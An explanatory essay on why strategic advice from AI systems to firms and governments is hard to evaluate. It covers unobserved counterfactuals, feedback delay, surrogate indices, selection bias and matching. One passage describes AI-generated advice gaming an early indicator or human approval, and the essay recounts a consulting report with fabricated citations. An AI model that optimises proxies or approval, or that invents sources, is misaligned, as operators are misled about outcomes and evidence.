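# Checking AI advice on business and policy strategy when outcomes come late and cannot be compared

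## What it would take to check a strategic recommendation

Checking an AI system's strategic advice to a firm or government means finding out whether the recommended course of action was better than the alternatives. An executive or official can ask a chatbot which market to enter, which programme to fund or which reform to pass, and get a fluent, reasoned answer within a minute. The results of following it arrive years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime, and nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Clients of human consultants have always had this problem. It is more pressing with AI because one system can advise thousands of organisations at once, and because its developers need a way to grade the advice to improve it.

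The *operator* is the person or organisation that receives a recommendation from an AI system and decides whether to carry it out. A *strategic recommendation* is advice on a costly, hard-to-reverse choice whose results unfold over years. Most of what people ask AI systems for is easier to check. A programmer can run a line of code and see within a minute whether it passes a test, and a lawyer can check a quotation against the statute. Both can easily compare the answer with something outside the AI system before anything depends on it. The difference is one of degree, since code can pass its tests and still fail a year later, but a board that has just read a recommendation to enter a new market has no test to run.

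*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, defines strategy as a process in which decision makers select actions to bring about a future they want. On that definition, every strategy depends on a belief that the chosen actions will cause the intended result.

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a grocery chain is losing customers to a discounter, and an AI system advises its managers to spend the money they have on home delivery, with warehouses, vans and an ordering app, instead of price cuts. In the second, an AI system advises a labour ministry to spend its fixed budget for unemployed people on vocational training, which takes months and teaches a trade, instead of job-search help such as coaching and interview practice.

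### The outcome that nobody sees

Statisticians have a compact notation for what the grocery chain would like to know. Let Y be the outcome that the operator cares about, say the chain's annual profit in the fifth year. Y(1) is the value of Y if the chain takes the recommended action, and Y(0) is its value if the chain does not. The effect of the action is the difference,

Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose the chain's profit is 50 million today, it builds its delivery service, and it earns 60 million in year five, so Y(1) is 60. The accounts will show 60 million whether or not the advice was good. If price cuts would have earned 45 million that year, the effect is +15 and the advice was good. If they would have earned 75 million, the effect is −15, and the advice cost the chain money even though its profits rose.

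The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). For any single unit, we can observe Y(1) or Y(0), but never both. One way around the problem is to estimate an average over many units. The ministry might be able to do that with its thousands of jobseekers, but the chain can't, because it makes its choice only once.

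Y(0) also needs a precise definition. "Without home delivery" could mean cutting prices or carrying on as before, and the two give different effects. The AI system recommended delivery instead of price cuts, so here Y(0) has to be profit under price cuts. Comparing the chain's profit in year five with its profit in the year before delivery started doesn't measure the effect of choosing delivery over price cuts.

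Four obstacles keep an operator from telling from the results what effect the advice had. First, the outcome that matters comes years after the decision, when the AI system that gave the advice may no longer be in service. Second, no record exists of the counterfactual, meaning what the rejected option would have produced. Third, a confounder such as healthy finances may influence both which chains follow the advice and how well they do, so comparing followers with non-followers picks up a difference that would exist without the advice (statisticians call this selection bias). Fourth, luck, such as a jump in fuel prices or a rival's bankruptcy, can make a sound choice end badly or a poor one end well.

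Waiting solves the problem of late outcomes, but it doesn't provide anything to compare them with. After ten years, the chain's directors know exactly how much profit they made, but they still don't know Y(0), the profit they would have made without following the recommendation.

A good forecast does not answer this question. The *Strategy Science* essay separates forecasting from predicting the effects of an action, using a ladder of questions adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the first rung, a firm asks what will happen if a trend continues. On the second, it asks what will happen if it takes a familiar action. On the third, it asks what would happen if it did something it has never done, and reasons from other firms or other countries. The fourth is for inventing a new kind of business. To show the difference between the first two, the essay describes a delivery company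 that sees a strong correlation between discount coupons and purchases and concludes that it should hand out more coupons, although they change the behaviour of only some customers. According to the essay, AI is strongest on the first rung, but a grocer that has never run a van is asking a question from the third.

### What a reader can check in a strategy paper

Much of a strategy paper can still be checked. The grocery chain's paper would give the number of households within reach of each shop, cite market studies, and multiply expected orders by the margin on each. Anyone with access to the sources can verify the household count, check that the studies exist and contain what the paper attributes to them, and redo the multiplication. The expected number of orders is a forecast, which can later be compared with actual orders. But the claim that delivery will beat price cuts appears in no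 source, and no later event will settle it.

A case from Australia shows how much these parts can differ. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, whose IT system automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. According to a document released by Australia's Department of Finance, the contract required Deloitte to compare the system's code with legislation and policy and to deliver a final report with options for improvement. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*. People Matters' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated report errors* says the firm admitted using generative AI.

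A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, who wrote to the department. A deputy secretary then passed the list of errors to Deloitte and asked for a reply by the end of the day. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a new version on 26 September 2025, with "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR replaced that version on 3 February 2026, so even the checkable part, the references and footnotes, took more than one attempt. In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department and accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. According to CFO Dive, the firm refunded a little over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

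Deloitte maintained, as People Matters also reported, that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. Nobody can refute that by reading footnotes. To learn whether the options for improvement were good ones, the department would have to adopt them, wait, and then work out how the system would have fared under some other option. But if the recommendations stand just as firmly without the invented papers, then those papers never supported them, and a reader who took the long reference list as a sign of support was misled about how well supported the recommendations were. The errors are evidence of how carelessly somebody assembled the report, but they are weak evidence about the merit of its advice, since a report with flawless footnotes could recommend the worst option.

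Better checking tools have the same limit. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking screen to BizChat, a program that writes business plans with AI for small entrepreneurs. The screen shows each section of the plan beside what the entrepreneur originally told the program, so that a wrong price or an invented product stands out. In three workshops with 14 people in all, participants went over their plans together. The work is early and the group small, and the screen is designed to test whether a plan is faithful to its owner's account. A business can fail even if its plan is faithful. When one participant took her printed plan to two people for feedback, one "said it is official" and the other "wanted to bulk it up", neither of which indicates whether the business will make money.

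The *Strategy Science* essay predicts that this boundary will decide where organisations let AI take over. It argues that firms hand decisions to a machine once it has a track record against a score that everyone accepts, whether or not it reasons as a human strategist would. Its analogy is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly pushed decisions towards machines once a verified measure showed that they did better. The essay lists four conditions: the firm can score decisions credibly and repeatedly, it can contain or reverse mistakes, it can state what a good result is without inviting people to game the measure, and it can hold someone responsible. Updating shelf prices in response to a competitor meets most of these, while the home-delivery plan meets perhaps only the last. The essay leaves open whether AI will come to do strategy by learning to reason about causes or by some other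 route that merely scores well. The second route would work only if someone first devised a way to score strategic decisions.

### How far executives and ministers ask AI for strategy

The figure that best supports the idea that chief executives are turning to AI for strategy comes from IBM, which sells AI, cloud computing and consulting. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey that IBM's in-house research group ran with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. It covered 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 geographies, mostly at large listed companies, and 64% said they were comfortable "making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input". The top of IBM's press release (2026) described them more mildly as comfortable using AI to help inform such decisions. A chief executive might well agree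 with the milder statement but not the stronger one, and neither shows whether executives have used AI this way.

IBM compares the 64% with a 2025 finding that 62% of chief executives thought generative AI too risky for their core business functions, and calls the difference a significant change of mindset. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show a change. A more telling result is the executives' estimate that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, often in areas such as price updates, stock allocation and the rerouting of shipments. Feedback on these decisions comes quickly, which fits the argument of the *Strategy Science* essay.

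The same study has a small example of the Y(0) problem. Companies in the top quarter of IBM's "AI-first" scale reported revenue growth 17% higher over three years than all the others. AI may have caused the difference, or companies that were growing anyway may have had more money to spend on AI. The method notes at the back describe the findings as associations and "not causal relationships", but the page that presents the 17% as a return on the recommended "plays" omits this caution.

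The evidence on boards of directors is thinner and more anecdotal. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes Lloyds Banking Group as the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Its executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful, and the fund has kept the system on as a pilot. Other accounts rest on the word of people with something to sell. The head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, told Birchall of a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, and the article also mentions a director at an acquisitive company who asks AI to argue against every deal. Board Intelligence,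 which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs and found that 49% of directors sit on boards that are reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. This figure does not show how many boards take strategic advice from AI. An administrator whose firm handles some 30,000 board meetings a year said that for now AI mostly summarises papers and tidies minutes.

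Ministers' use of AI is better documented. Tech.eu reported that the British government, answering a freedom-of-information request, said neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. It also reported that Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT for policy advice. A spokesperson confirmed that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct, so officials may still have used a model to prepare the advice they give them.

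Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that text from a language model ended up in an act of parliament, and that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the Spending Review of June 2025. His *New Statesman* article draws on dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked him not to name them. A representative of an AI company told him that the government uses the company's products to analyse new policies for education and defence. If his account of the Spending Review is right, it is the closest of these cases to a strategic recommendation at the centre of government. But this is a journalist's report, and analysing bids could mean anything from summarising them to ranking them.

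In Ireland the evidence comes from ministers' answers to parliamentary questions from the Labour politician Ged Nash, which The Irish Times collected. The answers describe departmental rules, not the ministers' own habits. The Department of Finance lets staff use AI only as an aid and bars its use to generate memos for government. The Department of Enterprise allows it for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", provided that staff make their own value judgements and take full responsibility for the result. The Department of Foreign Affairs does not let staff generate policy documents with AI. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, found a similar ban on AI-generated replies to members of parliament. Most of these rules govern who writes a text and who vouches for it. The Department of Enterprise also requires staff to make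 sure the output is factually correct. An official can do this for the unemployment figures in a memo on vocational training. But for the memo's advice to prefer training to job-search help, the official can only give approval, a judgement that the advice seems good before anyone has seen an outcome.

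## Outcomes that arrive years later, and the early indicators used in their place

The time between acting on a recommendation and seeing the result that matters is the *feedback delay*. Suppose an operator acts on r strategic recommendations a year, and each takes D years to show its result. After t years the operator has made rt decisions and, once t is larger than D, has seen the results of

r(t − D)

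of them. Take a ministry that makes 12 such decisions a year with a delay of four years. At the end of year five it has made 60 decisions and knows how 12 of them turned out, all from the first year. The other 48 are still open. There will always be 48 open, however long the ministry carries on, because the backlog is rD.

Making decisions more often doesn't make their results arrive any sooner. If the ministry made 24 decisions a year, it would have 24 results at the end of year five, all from year one. The grocery chain from the earlier example might make a choice on the scale of home delivery once every two years, which would give it three results after ten years. None of these results would have a Y(0) to compare it with.

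The AI systems also change in those four years. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

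If each model leads for seven weeks, about 30 models would take the lead during one four-year delay. A ministry that always consulted the current leader would have used about seven models in its first year, so its 12 results at the end of year five would average fewer than two per model. Operators can keep a model in service long after it loses first place, and the index does not measure the quality of strategic advice. But even a ministry that kept one model for a whole year would learn in year five about a system it had probably stopped using, and it would have to guess how much of that record applies to the successor.

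### How delay damages learning

People and organisations can learn from late results if they match each result with the decision that caused it. Suppose a factory manager has 100 hours of staff time a month. An hour of production earns 1 unit at once, and an hour spent improving the machines earns 2 units a year later. She moves 10 hours to improvement, and earnings fall from 100 to 90 a month. If she expects quick results, she concludes after three months that improvement doesn't pay and moves the hours back. Nine months later, earnings rise to 120 for three months, and she credits whatever she is doing at the time. If she had kept the new split, she would have earned 110 a month from the second year onwards.

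Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) used computer simulations to study this kind of error in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*. They tested four learning rules, which differed in complexity and rationality, on a simple resource allocation task. Their earlier paper, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describes the real situation they had in mind, in which people such as factory managers divide resources between activities that produce results after different delays. Misperceived delays can impede learning significantly, whatever the level of rationality, according to a summary of the work in Rahmandad's *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes* (2005).

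Because these learners are simulated, the result shows what can go wrong in principle but not how often managers make the mistake. Real managers also face a harder version of the task. *Effect of delays on complexity of organizational learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) argues that past actions influence present performance through the resources and capabilities a firm has built up, whereas formal models of learning usually assume that the payoff follows the action at once. The grocery chain's profit in year five would depend on the vans it bought in year one and on what its drivers had learned since, and nobody could tell the directors in advance whether to look for the result in year three or year eight.

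In a 1993 study, Mark Paich and John Sterman asked people to manage a simulated complex system with delays, feedback and nonlinear effects. According to Jia's *A Mathematical Definition System of System Dynamics* (1995), participants did poorly compared with what was possible, and far worse when the system contained a lot of feedback. Because the task combined delay with other difficulties, the poor scores can't be attributed to delay alone.

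### Early results with the wrong size or the wrong sign

Operators who can't wait usually turn to an *early indicator*, a measure that is available sooner and stands in for the final outcome. Statisticians call it a surrogate. Cancer researchers measure tumour size instead of survival, and education ministries look at test scores because adult earnings are decades away. The clearest evidence of how far an early indicator can mislead comes from cases where someone checked the real outcome years later.

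One of these is Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran in five cities. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 low-income families living in public or subsidised housing in very poor neighbourhoods and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a voucher towards private rent that, for the first year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group received none. Early evaluations found that adults had better mental and physical health and families were safer, but found no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older youth. It looked as if a better neighbourhood did little for people's economic prospects.

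Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and grouped the children by their age at the start. Children who were under 13 when their families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of those families used the voucher. For the children who moved with it, the estimated gain was $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average. They were also more likely to go to college. Children aged 13 to 18 at the start earned $967 a year less than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant, and adults gained little or nothing.

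The early results would still have been misleading at least ten years after the families joined. In a footnote to the same article, Chetty and colleagues report that they detect no effect on children's economic outcomes when they use only the data available up to 2008 and don't split the children by age. The children who would gain most were only just reaching working age by then, and pooling them with the older ones diluted any early gains. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts a child's life once, while each further year in a better neighbourhood adds a benefit, so only the younger children come out ahead. They acknowledge that the experiment can't prove this, since a child who moves earlier always spends longer in the new place.

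The gain among younger children is probably not just a result of splitting the sample until some group showed a gain. Chetty and colleagues took their hypothesis about young children from a separate study of more than five million families that moved, and fixed it before they went back to the data. They also ran a test that adjusts for all the subgroups earlier researchers had examined, and it rejected the hypothesis that the vouchers had no effect on the younger children (p < 0.01). Still, an adviser who recommended the vouchers in 1994 on economic grounds would have had no economic gains to point to for well over a decade.

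Online platforms have measured both the early and late effects of the same change in many more cases. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. A typical question was how a change to a ranking algorithm, tested for seven days, would affect the number of daily users six months later. Most participants thought the early and late effects rarely had opposite signs. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction became significant in the other. The size of the effect changes more often. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of more advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months.

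The exceptions that the participants named, where short-term and long-term effects had opposite signs, mostly involved changes that traded quality against immediate use, or companies that raised prices or extracted more revenue from their customers. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. When Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than the control group's a year later.

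It would be rash to apply the platforms' optimism about early indicators to strategic advice. The platforms mostly measure the long run in months, the changes they test are typically small, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Strategic recommendations are often the exceptions, where early results are a poor guide to later ones. Advice to raise prices, cut quality or invest now for a later return asks the operator to accept a loss at one time for a gain at another.

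### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

If a single early measure is unreliable, several together may do better, provided that there is a principled way to weigh them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose one. They start from a common situation. A trial has just begun, so researchers know who received a programme and how those people are doing so far. Separately, old records show how other people did early on and how they ended up, even if the records don't say who was in a programme. The method joins the two in three steps:

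1. In the old records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the early indicators and from background characteristics such as age and past earnings.
2. Use that model to predict the long-run outcome of each participant in the new trial. The prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction in the group that received the programme with the average in the control group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

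Suppose that in the labour ministry's old records, each extra quarter of work in the first year and a half goes with three extra quarters of work over nine years. In a new trial of job-search help, participants work half a quarter more than the control group during the first year and a half. The estimated nine-year effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 quarters of work. With several indicators, the ministry multiplies the effect on each by its weight in the old records and adds the results. The weights come from data, so the ministry doesn't have to judge whether a job matters more than a certificate.

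The method relies on three assumptions. W is whether a person received the programme, S is the early indicators, X is background characteristics and Y is the long-run outcome. P is E for people in the experiment and O for people in the old observational records. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and everything after the vertical bar is held fixed.

*Unconfoundedness* requires that, among people in the trial with the same background, nothing that affects their results also decided who received the programme:

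W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E.

A lottery guarantees this, which is why the method works best with a randomised trial.

*Surrogacy* requires that the early indicators capture everything the programme does to the outcome:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E.

The assumption is that, once we know a participant's early results and background, knowing whether she was in the programme does not help us predict how she will end up. This fails if the programme also works through a channel that the indicators miss, such as confidence that helps her only at a later promotion. Even without such a channel, a hidden cause of both early and late results, such as a person's health, is enough to break the assumption, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out.

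*Comparability* requires that early results mean the same thing in the old records as in the new trial:

P ⊥ Y | S, X.

Holding a job for six months may predict a person's later career less well in a boom than in a recession. If the old records come from a boom and the trial takes place in a recession, the prediction will be inaccurate.

With the data that the method is meant for, nobody can test these assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that, taken together, they have no testable implications as long as the long-run outcomes of the trial are missing. What researchers can do is ask how wrong the answer could be. Suppose surrogacy fails because the programme has some direct effect on the outcome that bypasses the indicators, and suppose this direct effect is never larger than c. If we leave out background characteristics, the error of the estimate is then at most

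c × E[ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))] / (ρ(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of trial participants who received the programme and ρ(S) is that share among participants with early results S. If the early results look the same in both groups, ρ(S) equals ρ everywhere, the fraction is 1, and the estimate can miss by the whole of c. If the early results differ sharply between the groups, the fraction shrinks. Without any limit on the direct effect, and with an outcome that can take any value, the data rule out no answer at all. So the operator has to bring in a judgement about c from outside.

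### What six quarters of data predicted in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work and whose long-run outcome was already known. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of GAIN in six counties. Riverside County urged people to accept any job they could find, while other counties relied more on training. Researchers followed participants for nine years.

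For the test, Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new trial, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set its long-run results aside. The old records covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with the information on who had been in the programme removed. The test measured how many quarters of early data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments were needed to recover the true nine-year effect in Riverside, an average increase of 6.4 percentage points in the quarterly employment rate. The table compares the surrogate index with the simpler method of taking the employment effect seen so far as the long-run effect.

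| Quarters of data used | Effect seen so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the shortcut's estimate is nearly twice the true effect, because Riverside's programme had a large early impact that faded. The index gives 6.1 points, which is close to the true effect, because the old records contain many people who found a job early and later lost it, so the fitted model gives early jobs a modest weight. The shortcut needs more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the nine-year result, while the index needs five. The index was also closer on earnings. The true effect was $249 a quarter, and after six quarters the index gave $239 and the shortcut $327.

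The success is a little less impressive than the table suggests, partly because the outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, so a sixth of it is already known after six quarters. The nine-year effect is also an estimate, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true figure might be somewhat above or below 6.4. Because Riverside's long-run results were available, Athey and colleagues could also test surrogacy directly. It clearly failed with three quarters of data or fewer, since being in the programme still predicted the nine-year outcome after they had accounted for the early results.

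Another analysis of the same scheme seems to point the other way. Riverside's work-first approach was widely considered the most successful in the state. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, compared work-first programmes with those that built up skills, and found that work-first did better in the early years but lost this advantage later. The published article, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (2006), also puts work-first ahead in the short run. A minister who had read only the early results would have ranked the two approaches with more confidence than the later results justified.

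The two analyses don't contradict each other because they make different comparisons. The surrogate index was used to estimate the effect of Riverside's programme compared with no programme, whereas Hotz and colleagues compared one kind of programme with another. They couldn't rely on the GAIN lottery alone, because it decided who entered the local programme and each county chose its own approach, so they had to adjust for striking differences between the counties' participants.

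Both findings can hold at once. In an invented example, work-first raises employment by 12 points for three years and by 3 points for the next six. Training has no effect for three years, while people study and then look for work, and raises employment by 9 points for the next six. Both average 6 points over nine years. After six quarters, the shortcut gives 12 points for work-first and zero for training. A surrogate index may get work-first right, because the old records show that early job gains fade. But it will put training near zero, because trainees' early results match those of the control group. Surrogacy fails for training because the benefit is a skill that early employment figures don't measure.

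So the Riverside test is good evidence that an index can correct for an effect that fades, but weaker evidence that it can rank programmes whose benefits arrive at different speeds. The labour ministry in our example has to rank such programmes. Its AI system advised vocational training over job-search help, and an index based on six quarters of employment data would tend to count against that advice whether or not it was right. An index that also included certificates earned or skills-test results might do better, if the old records contained them.

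### How far an index carries over to new decisions

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices, each with the smallest set of early indicators that has matched long-run results in a given field. If six quarters of data work for many job programmes, evaluators could use the same six quarters for the next one. The evidence from business so far comes from companies that can repeat similar tests many times. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with the results of Netflix experiments after two months. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but most tests showed no significant effect by either measure, so much of that agreement was easy to reach. If Netflix adopted only changes with a significantly positive effect, 79% of the changes that the index favoured would also have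 passed at two months, and the index would have identified 65% of all the changes that passed at two months.

Revenue over 18 months is closer to what a board cares about. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied rules for choosing which customers receive an intervention. It found that, after the first month, estimates from the index of early indicators were indistinguishable from those that used actual 18-month revenue. A rule that maximised only the first one to six months of revenue did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice.

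The platform experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found it hard to beat the simplest indicator, the early effect on the measure they cared about. The same indicator did very badly in Riverside, partly because it was judged by a different standard. The experts mostly asked whether an indicator led to the same decision as the long-run result. The Riverside indicator also meets that standard, since it correctly showed that the programme raised employment. It fails when the operator needs the size of the effect, to compare it with the cost or to choose between two programmes that both do some good.

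The participants were also sceptical about moving an index from one kind of decision to another. Weights learned from tests of notifications could mislead badly about a change to a ranking algorithm, and they go out of date as the tests change. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, but many still have too few long ones to learn an index from experiments alone. They can use ordinary records, as Athey and colleagues do, but a confounder such as free time may make people both more active now and more loyal later. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The estimates can also look more certain than they are, because the margin of error doesn't account for mistaken assumptions. A grocery chain that has never run a van has neither long experiments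 nor records of its own. It would have to borrow both from other chains, and could only guess whether those chains were comparable.

### When advice aims at the indicator

All of this assumes that the people giving the advice ignore the indicator. Once they start to aim at it, the relation between the indicator and the outcome tends to break down, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

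Athey and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with advertising. In old records, people who click on an advertisement are more likely to buy the product, because most clicks come from people who are interested in it. If a company that uses clicks as its early indicator tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks go up and the index predicts more sales, even though no more people want the product than before. Randomisation doesn't prevent this error, because the trial measures the effect on clicks correctly, but a click is now a weaker sign of interest in the product. A school that drills its pupils for one test creates the same problem for anyone who uses the scores to predict earnings.

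A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues a similar example. A platform finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises because of the notification, so it no longer indicates that people like the service.

An AI system can make this worse because it can produce and compare many options. Write an indicator as S = a + g, where a is the part that also improves the final outcome and g is the part that does not. In old records few people had tried to raise g, so changes in S mostly reflected changes in a. Suppose the grocery chain scores plans for its delivery service by predicted first-year orders and asks an AI system for the plan with the highest score. A plan can raise first-year orders through better service (a) or through heavy discounts on every customer's first ten orders (g).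 Discounts are easier, so the winner out of a hundred plans will probably offer generous ones, and the chain will see high early orders from customers who leave when the discounts end. The same problem applies to approval, which comes even earlier than first orders and which a developer can train a system to raise.

The final outcome can get worse while the indicator improves, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The simplest cause is harm that the indicator doesn't measure. Suppose the discounts bring in orders worth 6 million in year-five profit by the index's estimate, but also teach regular customers to wait for offers, which costs 8 million. The chain ends up 2 million worse off even though the indicator kept rising. Something similar may have happened to the Facebook users with weaker quality filters. More clickbait increased their activity in the first month, but it may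 also have made them like the feed less and less, which the activity figures didn't show until people began to stay away.

A hidden confounder makes such harm harder to spot. If it makes extra activity in old records appear to increase later loyalty more than it does, a small real benefit looks big enough to outweigh a loss elsewhere. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes this risk for digital services, where overall engagement can rise in the short term while overall retention falls in the long term.

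The average indicator can also improve while the average outcome worsens, even when a change affects the outcome only through the indicator. For example, a change might add one minute a day for 90 casual users, who would have stayed anyway, and take five minutes a day from 10 devoted ones, some of whom then quit. Average time rises by 0.4 minutes a day, but the service loses users.

Several indicators are harder to game than one. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring both clicks and time spent on the seller's website, since clickbait raises clicks but adds little time on the site. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to cases where a hidden confounder affects both early and late results. Even with these changes, an index can still fail when a new kind of advice works in ways the old records don't cover.

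That requires waiting for real outcomes in at least a few cases. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that even a handful of long experiments was worth running, because without them nobody can tell whether an index still works. The ministry with 12 decisions a year could do this on a small scale. In year five, it could compare the predicted and actual effects of any first-year programme it had tested against a control group. But if it had since started to choose programmes by those early indicators, a good match for the first-year programmes would be weak evidence about the advice it is following in year five.

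## The missing comparison: what would have happened otherwise

An operator never sees Y(0), the outcome without the advice, so the usual substitute is someone else's outcome. This comparison can get even the sign of the effect wrong. Firms that followed an AI system's recommendation may grow faster than firms that ignored it even if the advice slowed their growth.

### How harmful advice can look helpful

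Suppose an AI system recommends the same reorganisation to 100 firms, of which 50 are well run and 50 badly run. Without it, the well-run firms would grow by 10% a year and the badly run ones by 2%. The reorganisation cuts growth by 2 percentage points in any firm that carries it out. Well-run firms are better at getting things done, so 40 of them follow the advice, compared with 10 of the badly run ones.

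| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers (50) | 40 firms at 8% | 10 firms at 0% | 6.4% |
| Non-followers (50) | 10 firms at 10% | 40 firms at 2% | 3.6% |

The firms that followed the advice grew 2.8 points faster than the others, so the advice appears to have added 2.8 points of growth, even though it harmed every firm that took it.

To see where the 2.8 comes from, let W be 1 for followers and 0 for the others, and let E stand for an average. Followers show us their Y(1) and the others show us their Y(0). Subtract one average from the other, then subtract and add back what the followers would have achieved without the advice:

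Organizations that followed an AI's advice (W = 1) may have had different outcomes from those that did not (W = 0) even without the advice. If Y is an organization's observed outcome, and Y(1) and Y(0) are its outcomes with and without following the advice, then the difference in average outcomes between the two groups is E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1] + (E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0]). The first term on the right is the average effect of the advice on the organizations that followed it. The second, in parentheses, is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the groups if neither had followed the advice. Separating the two requires an estimate of E[Y(0) | W = 1], the average outcome the organizations that followed the advice would have had without it, which is never observed.

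The left side is the observed difference. The first term on the right is the effect on the followers, and the bracket is the selection bias. In the example, the followers would have grown by (40 × 10 + 10 × 2)/50 = 8.4% if they had ignored the advice, while the others grew by 3.6%. The selection bias is therefore 8.4 − 3.6 = 4.8 points. Adding it to the effect of −2 points gives the observed difference of 2.8 points.

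This identity holds for any data, but we can observe only its left side. An observed difference of 2.8 could equally come from advice that adds 2.8 points with no bias. A larger sample doesn't help. With 100,000 firms in the same proportions, the followers would still be 2.8 points ahead, and the evaluator would only be more certain of a misleading number.

The bias can also make good advice look bad. Suppose the advice adds 2 percentage points to growth, but mostly struggling firms turn to an AI system for help, so 10 well-run and 40 badly run firms follow it. The followers then grow by 5.6% and the others by 8.4%, so the advice appears to lower growth by 2.8 points.

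### Matching and differences in differences

The simplest correction is *matching*, which compares each follower with a similar non-follower. In the first example, well-run followers grew by 8% and well-run non-followers by 10%. Badly run followers didn't grow, while badly run non-followers grew by 2%. In both pairs, followers grew by 2 percentage points less, which is the true effect.

Matching works here because we know which firms are well run. If the evaluator's records contained only size and industry, and these were unrelated to management quality, matching on them would leave the full 4.8-point bias. Like the surrogate index, matching relies on unconfoundedness, the assumption that firms that look alike in the records would have done equally well without the advice. It also requires *overlap*, which means that some non-followers are similar to the followers. If all 50 well-run firms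 had followed the advice, the evaluator would have no well-run non-followers to compare them with.

When there are many characteristics to match on, close matches are rare. Evaluators then often use the *propensity score*, which is the probability that a firm with given characteristics follows the advice. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if unconfoundedness holds, matching on this one number is enough. If a hidden characteristic affects both the decision and the result, matching on the score fails, as any other matching would.

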